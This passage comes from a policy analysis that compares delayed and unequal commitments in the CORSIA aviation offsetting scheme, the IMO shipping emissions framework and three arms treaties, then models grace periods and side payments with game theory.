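| Second, 2027–35 | States with enough air traffic, plus volunteers | 134 at the start | 880 to 1,350 million tonnes expected |

Here a formula decides which states have obligations, whereas countries set their own under the Paris Agreement. From 2027 a state must take part if it had more than 0.5 percent of international air traffic in 2018, or if it was among the states with the most traffic that together accounted for 90 percent of the total. Traffic is the weight of paying passengers and cargo multiplied by the distance flown. Least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

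Only the large developing countries' exemption ends before CORSIA itself does in 2035. The poor, island and landlocked states keep theirs until then. The formula uses 2018 traffic, so a country whose airlines grow rapidly in the 2020s can stay out for the whole period unless governments change the rule.

Many states with the lasting exemption volunteered anyway, making up 56 of the 130 volunteers for 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025). Joining places little burden on a small state, since airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights have no obligations under the scheme. The number of participating states is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world's flying the scheme covers.

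### The route rule

CORSIA grants exemptions by route rather than by airline. It requires offsets for a flight only if the states at both ends take part. In 2026 France takes part and China does not, so flights between Paris and Beijing are exempt for both Air France and Air China. If Air China flew between Paris and New York, it would have to meet the same offsetting terms as Air France. An exemption for Chinese airlines would have given Air China lower costs than Air France on the same route, much as Kyoto gave an advantage to factories in countries without targets.

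The rule still leaves some distortions. A passenger flying from Paris to Sydney can change planes in Beijing, with both flights exempt, or in Singapore, with both covered.

The rule also magnifies the effect of each absence, because a missing state takes foreign airlines' flights on its routes out of the scheme along with those of its own airlines. If participating states had 80 percent of the world's air traffic and flights linked states at random, only 64 percent of flights would count. No other airline has to make up for the exempt emissions. The group Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders, cited in Euronews (2026), estimates that CORSIA actually covers about 60 percent of international aviation's carbon dioxide.

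Equal treatment on a route also depends on enforcement, which the resolution leaves to each airline's home government. If one government does not make its airlines buy credits, those airlines compete on covered routes against airlines that buy them.

### What airlines owe

To calculate how much it must offset, each airline multiplies its covered emissions by a growth factor, which is the share of all airlines' covered emissions above the baseline. GreenAir News reports that in 2024, the first year airlines had to offset anything, covered emissions were 361.2 million tonnes and the baseline was 305.5 million. The excess was 55.6 million tonnes, or 15.4 percent of the total. An airline with 10 million tonnes of covered emissions had to offset 1.54 million, whether it had grown or shrunk since 2019.

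An airline's own growth does not enter the calculation until 2033, and then has a weight of only 15 percent. This favours fast-growing airlines, many of them in developing countries. India's aviation regulator, in a presentation for an ICAO seminar, assumed that the country's international emissions would grow by 7.8 percent a year.

Governments have already had to change the baseline. They originally aimed to hold net emissions at their 2020 level, but the pandemic grounded so many aircraft that year that the limit would have been far stricter than intended. For the pilot phase they used 2019 emissions instead, and traffic was still so low that no airline owed offsets. At their 2022 assembly they set the baseline from 2024 onwards at 85 percent of the 2019 level. If they had kept the full 2019 level, airlines would have owed offsets for 1.7 million tonnes in 2024, about a thirtieth of what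 they actually owe.

Airlines must hand in their credits for 2024 to 2026 by 31 January 2028. *CORSIA at a crossroads*, an Environmental Defense Fund article by Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas (2026), reports that ICAO expects them to need 100 to 150 million. That looks too low, because three years at the 2024 level would require 167 million and passenger traffic set a record in 2025. The airline association IATA expects more than 200 million, at a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion.

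By July 2026 the approved programmes had issued only about 41 million eligible credits. Barata and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to missing authorisations from the countries that host the projects. These authorisations are meant to stop two parties from counting the same reduction. Fourteen countries had the necessary arrangements in place.

Even so, the scheme costs airlines little. IATA's figures imply a price of $20 to $25 a credit. Airlines had to offset 15.4 percent of their covered emissions in 2024, so the cost was $3 to $4 per tonne of covered emissions.

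### The largest aviation states before 2027

ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) lists 134 participating states from January 2027, four more than in 2026. The newcomers include China, India and Brazil (AeroXplorer, *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*), so coverage should rise by much more than the number of states.

China pulled out of the early phase, according to Cuff's *Pilot problems?*. In 2019 China and Russia, with India's backing, demanded a secret ballot on whether to reaffirm CORSIA, which they thought penalised developing countries. The motion passed by 92 votes to 25, according to The Daily Star's *Civil aviation aims for long-term CO2 cuts*. China has since softened its tone, saying at ICAO's 2025 assembly that it was "willing to reduce the scope of our reservations". ATAG's *ICAO Assembly/42* (2025), an industry report, called this a significant shift, but the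 statement did not promise that Chinese airlines would buy credits.

India's regulator has said the country will join in 2027, and in September 2026 India defended CORSIA against regional charges in the paper *CORSIA and Regional Market-Based Measures* (2026). India's airlines are less willing. Rediff's *Indian airlines face turbulence over new global emission norms* (2025) reported that the head of SpiceJet called the targets impossible and said they had to be opposed. Russia argued in 2022 for moving away from CORSIA altogether because it relies on credits from outside aviation.

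The United States already participates, and it may turn out to be the biggest problem. Its airlines emitted more than 55 million tonnes on covered routes in 2024, about 15 percent of the total, and so owe roughly 8.5 million credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *US airlines set for huge share of 2024 CORSIA carbon offset demand* (2026). The campaign group Carbon Market Watch, in *presidential pardon gives no cost airlines the all clear* (2026), puts the bill at $126.9 million and expects that the airlines will not pay and that the Trump administration will not make them. In April 2026, campaigners wrote in the *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026) that Russia, China, Brazil, India and the United States had not yet put CORSIA into national law.

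The EU has tried to apply pressure from outside. In 2012 it suspended its own carbon charge on flights to and from other continents so that ICAO could negotiate a global measure. In July 2026 the European Commission concluded that CORSIA was too weak and that its participants accounted for less than the 70 percent of international aviation emissions that EU law requires. It proposed that, from 2029, the EU charge flights from Europe to destinations within 5,000 kilometres, deducting what airlines pay under CORSIA. As GreenAir News points out, flights to the United States, China, India and Brazil would stay exempt, so the plan would put little pressure on four of the five states whose compliance is most in doubt. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

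### Shipping: the same rules for every ship

A shipowner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama without moving the company or changing where the ship sails. If ships registered in developing countries had a grace period, owners would re-register their ships there. The IMO therefore applies its rules to ships regardless of flag. Exempting routes, as aviation does, would be easier to exploit at sea, because a ship can add a stop at an exempt port.

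In 2023 IMO members set a goal of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which was meant to achieve that goal. It would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). It would limit the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy a ship uses, including those from making the fuel.

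Each year from 2028 to 2035 has two limits, a lenient "base" target and a stricter "direct compliance" target. The owner of a ship that meets the stricter target owes nothing. Otherwise, the owner pays $100 for each tonne between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the lenient one. *ΙΜΟ* (2026), from the Greek site Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports these two prices as the ends of a range. Suppose a ship emits 100,000 tonnes, and the two targets would have allowed it 90,000 and 80,000 tonnes for the same energy. Its owner owes $3.8 million for the 10,000 tonnes above the lenient target and $1 million for the 10,000 tonnes between the targets.

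The payments would go into a fund that rewards the use of the cleanest fuels and helps developing countries, so poorer countries would get money instead of extra time. Small island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already saw the framework as a compromise.

Clean fuel is scarce and expensive. Biofuels made up 1.2 percent of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025. In October 2026, sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule in Singapore, compared with $22.78 for ordinary fuel oil, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026).

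### From approval to a new text

Governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by a very narrow margin (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026).

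Support then recovered somewhat. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports a University College London count from a session that ended in May 2026, in which 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. Of the 59, ten had abstained the year before and five had voted for the delay. The 51 included the United States, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries.

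At the next session, which closed on 4 December 2026, governments agreed on an outline for a new text instead of voting. They will negotiate the text in April 2027. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

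The outline is a more phased version of the framework. All ships would start on a single limit that later splits into two, with gentler cuts at first and steeper ones later. The outline doesn't give the date of the split or the size of the cuts, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Owners who miss a target might also be able to invest in clean shipping projects, and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option.

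The outline's first compliance period starts in January 2030, two years later than in the framework. Members must circulate substantial changes for six months before adopting them, and the rules take effect 16 months after adoption. If governments agree on a text in April 2027, the rules could take effect in about February 2029 at the earliest, leaving less than a year for delays. In a statement attached to the draft, Tonga called it "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

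### Two schedules compared

CORSIA's long delay helped governments reach an agreement and keep it. In 2016 they accepted a duty that would not apply to the largest developing countries for more than ten years, and the scheme survived a hostile vote, a pandemic and a change of baseline. China objected less as the date approached, which suggests it had not just been putting off a refusal. But the delay also left enforcement to later governments. For example, a different US administration from the one that backed CORSIA in 2016 would have to make American airlines pay in 2028.

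Shipping negotiators put the price, the targets and a start date less than three years away into one package, so opponents could tell their voters and shipowners what it would cost. The new outline defers the hardest part, the second tier, without setting a date for it. This is less firm than CORSIA, whose members knew from the start which year the exemption would end, and closer to a promise to negotiate again.

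Timing may not be the reason CORSIA survived and the shipping framework stalled, though. A CORSIA credit costs $20 to $25, while the shipping framework charges up to $380 a tonne. Airlines can meet their duty without changing fuel, which matters a lot to oil exporters. Airlines also preferred CORSIA to the EU's charge, and in 2016 the US government favoured a deal. The shipping framework passed its first vote in April 2025 with the same prices and dates that governments balked at six months later, so something else must have changed in between, and American threats are the obvious candidate.

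The two cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of delay. Comparing airlines' payments will give better evidence. American airlines' first credits are due in January 2028. If the next three-year cycle follows the same timetable, Chinese and Indian airlines' first credits will be due in January 2031, more than fourteen years after governments agreed on the scheme.

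## Arms treaties: unequal limits and destruction deadlines

Aviation negotiators limited the advantage from unequal terms by giving every airline on a route the same obligations. Arms negotiators cannot do this because the advantage is military, and a navy's usefulness depends on how large other navies are. By contrast, when China cuts its emissions, every other country benefits, regardless of how much that country emits.

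Suppose two countries have ten and six battleships. If each scraps four, the second country's fleet falls from 60 percent of the first's to 33 percent. A grace period would be even harder to accept. If the first country cut to five ships at once and the second had ten years to follow, the second would have the stronger navy throughout that time. A poorer country's delay in cutting emissions loses other countries some trade and some climate benefit, but a rival's delay in cutting arms may leave them open to attack.

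Arms treaties have set both unequal and equal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the ratio between its members' navies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defined which countries count as nuclear powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member to destroy all its chemical weapons.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: a fixed ratio

The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Naval Gazing (2018) gives the final allowances as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio of the American, British and Japanese allowances was therefore 5:5:3.

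Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 percent, the United States would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage, too little by that estimate to defeat Japan's defense, and at 60 percent it would have 1.67 times, which was enough. The difference between the two limits was 52,500 tons, the weight of one and a half new battleships.

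Japan accepted the lower figure partly because Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, reasoned that the treaty would shrink the American fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against American industry. The reference article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him calling the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

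The limits also changed over time. Under the treaty text at HistoryCentral, the parties could start no new capital ships until ten years after 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions, including two British battleships. After that, they could replace ships that had reached twenty years of age, within the same ratio. Before this second phase began, they agreed in the London treaty of 1930 (reprinted by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) to start no replacements from 1931 to 1936, which extended the halt to about fifteen years.

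Navies shifted their competition to ships that the ratio did not cover. Under the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, any warship displacing more than 10,000 tons counted as a capital ship. Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage limits, but countries could build any number of cruisers and submarines. Navies soon built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. This shift resembles leakage under the Kyoto Protocol.

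The gap was partly a concession to secure French membership. France had at first demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what it got, and it accepted less partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan did not close most of the gap among themselves until 1930, when Japan got equality in submarines and about 70 percent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers.

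The treaty ran until at least the end of 1936. A party could end it then or later with two years' notice and without giving a reason, as Finke (2026) points out in a survey of precedents for limits on AI, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five. In 1934 Japan asked for the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. They refused, and Japan gave notice that December.

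The others tried to keep some limits without Japan. A new treaty in 1936 restricted battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. Japan then built the *Yamato*, with guns of about 18 inches.

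The fixed ratio stopped a battleship race for fifteen years, and by Yamamoto's reasoning Japan would have fallen further behind without it. But Japanese nationalists resented the lower rank, and better terms did not satisfy them. After the London treaty improved Japan's share in several classes, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through. The ratio probably did not cause the war that followed. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, while the limits were still in force, for reasons that had little to do with battleships.

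The treaty's weakness was that it had no provision for Japan to graduate to a higher limit. Japan could exceed 60 percent only if its rivals agreed or the treaty ended, and the treaty set the date from which Japan could end it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a permanent line and an undated promise

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. No other country can join them without an amendment to the treaty, which all five would have to approve.

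Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must open their civilian nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The original non-nuclear members had to start negotiating the inspection terms within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The treaty does not require the nuclear states to accept such inspections. Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date for either.

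The treaty has nevertheless attracted 191 parties. One likely reason is that the rival most countries worry about is a neighbour that the treaty also bars from having nuclear weapons. Argentina, for example, gains more from Brazil's promise not to build them than it loses from the United States keeping its own. The treaty suited India badly because it let China keep its weapons, and China had fought a war with India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India stayed out and built its own weapons, and so did its rival Pakistan. Israel never joined either. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many members do not recognise its exit. These four are the only countries beyond the original five that have nuclear weapons today.

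Disputes over Article VI began early. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* describes how countries without nuclear weapons complained that the treaty placed its emphasis on their duties and almost none on those of the nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union replied by pointing to their first agreements limiting strategic weapons. Article VI contains no date or number, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

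### The extension of 1995

The NPT gave countries without nuclear weapons one deadline they could use in bargaining. After twenty-five years, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that many developing countries feared an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals permanently. According to the Acronym Institute, observers saw two likely outcomes, an indefinite extension by majority vote or a rolling twenty-five-year extension by consensus. The second would have given those countries another chance to bargain in 2020.

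Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking an indefinite extension of the NPT to a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals. The package passed without a vote, with a resolution on the Middle East added to win over Arab states. The disarmament goals, listed in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995), include both dated and undated promises, which allows a small comparison between the two.

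- Governments were to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests "no later than 1996". They did so that September.
- They were to start talks immediately on a ban on producing material for bombs, and to conclude them early. No such treaty exists.
- The nuclear states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons, with no date or amount.

Governments clearly kept only the promise that had a date, but that date applied to negotiating the test ban, not to bringing it into force. The ban has still not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A date also does not guarantee that negotiations will finish. In 2000 the NPT's members set a goal of completing the treaty on bomb material within five years, and they missed it.

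Nuclear arsenals have shrunk despite the weak wording of the third promise. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. However, most of the cuts came after the Cold War ended, and many were made under treaties between Washington and Moscow that set numerical limits and deadlines. The last of these treaties, New START, has expired. Article VI may have encouraged such treaties, but it did not require the two governments to replace New START.

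### The review conferences since 1995

The members meet about every five years to review progress. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on twenty-two actions. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document.

None of these three conferences broke down directly over Article VI. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

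The drafts are better evidence of what happened to the promise. In 2026 the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they disagreed about much else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut or weakened between the first draft and the last, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of countries that expand their arsenals, and a successor to New START. The list also includes the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, which answered the fear developing countries had in 1995. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's failure to reach consensus on the nuclear states' resistance as well as the Iran war.

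The five are also divided among themselves by their relative positions. The United States wants China in any new talks on limits. At the conference, a Chinese official called this an attempt to shift the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal. Developing countries made much the same argument about emissions at Berlin in 1995. But an American president who cut first would have to consider how far China might catch up.

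The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences have little power to settle these disputes. Since the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, countries without nuclear weapons can no longer use the threat of refusing to renew it as leverage. Ninety-five of them have signed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. The next review conference is due in 2031.

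### The Chemical Weapons Convention: the same end for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons for all its members and sets stages for destroying existing stocks. The table applies the stages for the most dangerous category, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas, to the two largest stockpiles. It rounds Russia's declared stock to 40,000 tonnes and the United States' to 28,000.

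| Deadline | Share destroyed | Russia may still hold (tonnes) | United States may still hold (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | 39,600 | 27,700 | 11,900 |
| April 2002 | 20% | 32,000 | 22,400 | 9,600 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 22,000 | 15,400 | 6,600 |
| April 2007 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the percentages are equal, neither country's relative position worsens during destruction, and the difference between their stocks falls to zero. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which reproduces these rules, refers to a "principle of levelling out" and to the parties' interest in "undiminished security" during destruction. The small first step let governments test their equipment and gain confidence in the inspections before giving up much, and they could leave more than half the stock until the last three years.

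The deadlines counted from the day the convention took effect, so a country that joined a few years later got less time. The ozone treaty's grace period had the opposite effect. A country could ask to delay one of the earlier stages, but it still had to catch up by the next. It could also ask for up to five more years to finish, though no extension could run past April 2012.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check each country's declaration against what is in its stores, seal the stores where necessary, and verify the destruction of the weapons. Countries may not dump the weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits, which makes destruction slow and expensive.

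### Why Russia and the United States were late

Countries with smaller chemical weapons stockpiles destroyed them roughly on time. South Korea finished in July 2008 and India in March 2009, both within their extensions, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Albania, whose incinerator broke down, finished destroying its sixteen tonnes in July 2007, a few months late. Russia and the United States received extensions to April 2012 and missed that date too.

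According to Koplow's *Train Wreck* (2012), the United States destroyed 1 percent of its chemical weapons stock by September 1997 and 20 percent by July 2001, both ahead of schedule. In 1985 the government had expected to finish within nine years for $1.7 billion. By 2012 it expected to spend more than $38 billion and finish in late 2023.

Much of the delay was political, although the weapons were also old and some leaked. People living along the likely routes did not want nerve gas passing through, so Congress barred the army from moving the weapons between states, and the army had to build a destruction plant at each of nine sites. Congress also responded to local fears about incinerator smoke by requiring other methods at two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, before anyone had shown that these worked on such a scale. In 2010 the Defense Department concluded that the only option with a reasonable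 chance of finishing by 2017 was to ship the remaining weapons to existing incinerators, which the law did not allow.

Russia started its programme during the economic collapse of the 1990s. It relied at first on American and other Western aid and later paid from its own budget, spending more than $5 billion in all, according to HeraldNet's *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons*. By the end of 2011, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 60 percent of Russia's most dangerous weapons and 90 percent of America's.

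The members expected the deadline to be missed and decided in December 2011 how to respond. The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) required Russia, the United States and Libya to finish "in the shortest time possible" and to name their own completion dates. The three countries had to report on their progress at every regular meeting of the executive council and receive visiting delegations, and the inspectors reported separately on that progress. The decision contained no penalties. Iran objected that it did not declare the three countries in breach or set a short time limit. Koplow, an American law professor, thought the United States should publicly admit the violation, because using skilful diplomacy to soften the reaction would weaken respect for treaties.

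Russia moved its target for destroying its chemical weapons from 2015 to 2020, according to RFE/RL, and the OPCW (2017) confirmed that it finished on 27 September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. That was more than eleven years after the final deadline but before 30 September 2023, the date the government had committed to, according to the US Department of Defense (2023). The OPCW (2023) has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in total.

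After 2012 the arrangement was much like the Paris Agreement, in that countries set their own dates, reported regularly and faced no penalties. It worked better because countries chose only when to finish, and inspectors could measure what was left. The countries that held the weapons also wanted to get rid of them. American officials had classed 90 percent of the stockpile as obsolete by the early 1980s, and Congress ordered its destruction in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Part of the American effort would therefore have happened without the treaty. The treaty's contribution is easier to see in the inspections and, in Russia's case, in the foreign help that came with the duty to destroy its weapons.

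Chemical weapons can remain after declared stocks are destroyed. Four countries were still outside the convention in 2023, and inspectors who count declared weapons may never see hidden ones. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed Russia.

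### What separates the three treaties

| | Washington | Non-Proliferation | Chemical Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final limits | Unequal | Unequal unless the five disarm | Zero for all |
| Main date | End of 1936, when the limits could lapse | None for disarmament | 2007, or 2012 with an extension |
| Inspection | None | Compulsory only for states without the weapons | All declared stocks |
| Outcome | Ended after Japan's notice | Few new nuclear states, no disarmament | All declared stocks destroyed, years late |

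A temporary imbalance is easier to accept when all parties will end up with the same limit. Russia could hold more chemical weapons than the United States in 2004 because both were due to have none in 2007. Japan's 60 percent naval limit included no later step to equality, so its opponents at home could judge it only by the lower rank it gave Japan. The nuclear states have also promised to disarm, but they set no deadline, so nobody can say when they are late.

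The kind of date a treaty sets matters. Japan could stop complying with the Washington treaty after a set date, whereas Russia and the United States had to finish destroying their chemical weapons by the date in the chemical treaty. Inspection made delay less alarming, because other members could tell a slow programme from a secret reserve. The Washington powers had no inspectors, and Finke notes that several of them broke the limits in spirit or outright.

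These differences in treaty design may matter less than how important the weapons were to their owners' security. Battleships were central to it in 1922, and nuclear warheads are today, but chemical weapons had become a storage hazard. At the end of 2011 Russia still held about 16,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 2,800, and neither government treated the difference as a reason to stop destroying its own.

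## What game theory says about delayed and unequal commitments

Russia and the United States could miss their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons without a serious quarrel because neither wanted the weapons anymore. Emission cuts are a harder problem because countries can free ride on each other's cuts. Even a simple version of economists' models of free riding can show how a grace period changes a country's decision to join.

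Barrett (1994) argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that, with no authority above governments, a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would rather leave and no outsider would rather join.

### Ten countries with one cut each

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a model in which all countries are equal and each either cuts its emissions or does not. Suppose there are ten countries. Each can cut by one unit a year, which costs it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so without an agreement no country cuts.

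| Countries that cut | Yearly result for each country that cuts | Yearly result for each country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Three countries would lose by cutting together, so four is the smallest group worth forming. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero, so all four stay. A fifth country gets 4 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With four countries cutting, all ten together gain 26 a year, compared with 65 if all ten cut.

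In Barrett's model, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country. Large groups therefore hold together when there is little to gain from cooperation. If a cut cost the country making it 9.5 and gave each of ten countries a benefit of 1, all ten would join, because nine would lose by carrying on without the tenth. But each would gain only 0.5.

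The result is similar when members can choose how much to cut. In a ten-country example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, only three countries join, and their agreement achieves about 12 percent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

Whether groups stay this small depends on what a country expects to happen if it leaves. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes models in which countries look further ahead and expect others to follow them out. In the ten-country case, a group of eight could then be stable. Each member gets 4.5, but the first to leave would end up with 4, because others would follow until only four remained. No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, but the remaining members had little to save by leaving.

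### Adding a ten-year delay

The fifth country could join at once but start cutting only after ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a loss ten years away counts for 61 percent of the same loss today, so losing 2.5 a year starting in ten years is as bad as losing about 1.5 a year starting now. The delay reduces the loss from joining but does not eliminate it, so delay alone does not give the country a reason to join.

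A payment for joining, or a trade penalty for staying out, can offset the loss from joining. If it is worth 2 a year from the start, it is enough to offset the loss of 1.5 with the delay, but not the loss of 2.5 without it.

The example assumes that costs stay fixed and technology does not improve. The joiner's own cut comes ten years later, so its benefit is also delayed. The payment must also start at once, because if it started in ten years, it would be worth only 1.2 a year today, and the country would stay out.

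The delay leaves the other members worse off. An immediate cut by the fifth country is worth 4 a year to the four of them, so they could pay the full 2.5 and still be 1.5 ahead. A cut that starts in ten years is worth only about 2.5 to them, and paying 2 leaves them about 0.5 ahead. They should offer a delay only if they cannot raise enough money or apply enough pressure to get an immediate cut.

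The ozone treaty fits this example well, since its delay attracted few developing countries until the Fund existed.

### Unequal countries and side payments

Countries differ in what an emissions cut costs them and how much they value it. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, a working paper, finds that these differences have no important effect on the extent of cooperation unless some countries pay others. According to Harstad's survey, large differences can make such payments necessary for a large group to form.

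If the fifth country could make its cut for 2 instead of 3.5, it would lose only 1 by joining. The four members could then each pay it 0.3, a total of 1.2, and everyone would gain.

Paying a fifth country to join a group of four gives each original member a reason to leave. In the group of four, if one member left, the other three would stop cutting emissions. In a group of five, the remaining four would still gain by continuing, so an original member could leave and let the rest pay. Side payments can therefore enlarge the group only if the countries that pay are committed to it for some other reason.

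According to Barrett, every industrial country in the ozone treaty gained so much from banning ozone-depleting gases that it would have wanted to do so alone. Few rich countries would make deep emission cuts alone, so the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, is a less promising model for climate policy than its success suggests. Kyoto's project credits sent money to developing countries without requiring them to accept a limit in return.

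The example also assumes that everyone knows what a cut costs. In practice, a country can exaggerate its costs or create new ones, as China did with its halon plants.

### Cheaper technology as a reason to wait

If technology improves, a delay can reduce a country's loss as well as postpone it. Suppose the cost of a cut falls from 3.5 to 2 within ten years. The fifth country then loses 1 a year when its cuts begin, which is equivalent to losing about 0.6 a year starting today. A small payment would be enough to persuade it to join.

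Cheaper cuts can also lead countries to leave the original group. If a cut costs 2.9, three countries gain by cutting together, so the fourth can leave without the others stopping, and it then gets 3 a year instead of 1.1. At a cost of 1.5, only two countries remain in the group. Technology solves the problem completely only if it lowers the cost below 1, because each country then gains from cutting whatever the others do, and no agreement is necessary.

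The substitutes for CFCs in spray cans came close to this, as did the newer refrigerant in China's air conditioners.

The assumption that costs fall while everyone waits is weak. They usually fall because someone is building and selling the new equipment, as rich countries did first under the ozone treaty. If every large country has a grace period at the same time, nobody pays for the early, expensive versions.

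A country may also invest too little because others take advantage of its investment. In Harstad's model, a country that builds wind farms will emit less later. That reduces the damage from an extra tonne of emissions, so other countries emit more. Each country therefore has a reason to let others build the wind farms.

### When the deep cut falls due

In the example with a delay and a penalty of 2, the fifth country joins because it weighs the penalty against a distant loss. Ten years later, it can either pay the penalty of 2 a year or lose 2.5 a year by cutting, so it leaves.

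Because of this time inconsistency, an incentive large enough to get a country to sign may be too small to make it carry out the cut. The fifth country would stay in only if the penalty exceeded 2.5 by the end of the delay or the cost of the cut fell below 3.

Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto fits this pattern. Its target, acceptable in 1997, had become expensive by 2011, and it faced little penalty for leaving. Pledges of net zero by 2050 or later have the same problem on a larger scale. The CFC phase-out is the main counterexample. Developing countries had agreed to it two decades in advance, and most completed it, but by then substitutes were cheap and nearly every trading partner belonged to the treaty.

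According to Harstad, if cheating would end all cooperation, a country will keep a promise to make the full cut only if it values a gain in the next period at least half as much as the same gain today. At a 5 percent discount rate, other countries could take about 14 years to respond to cheating before the promise became unenforceable, or about 28 years if the cut were half as deep. Early, shallow steps are therefore easier to enforce than the deeper ones that follow.

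The threat to end all cooperation may not be credible, though. Barrett points out that once a country had cheated, the others would usually do better by making a new deal than by punishing it. If countries cannot rule out such a deal, full cooperation can survive among at most four of them with the costs and benefits used here, even if they meet year after year.

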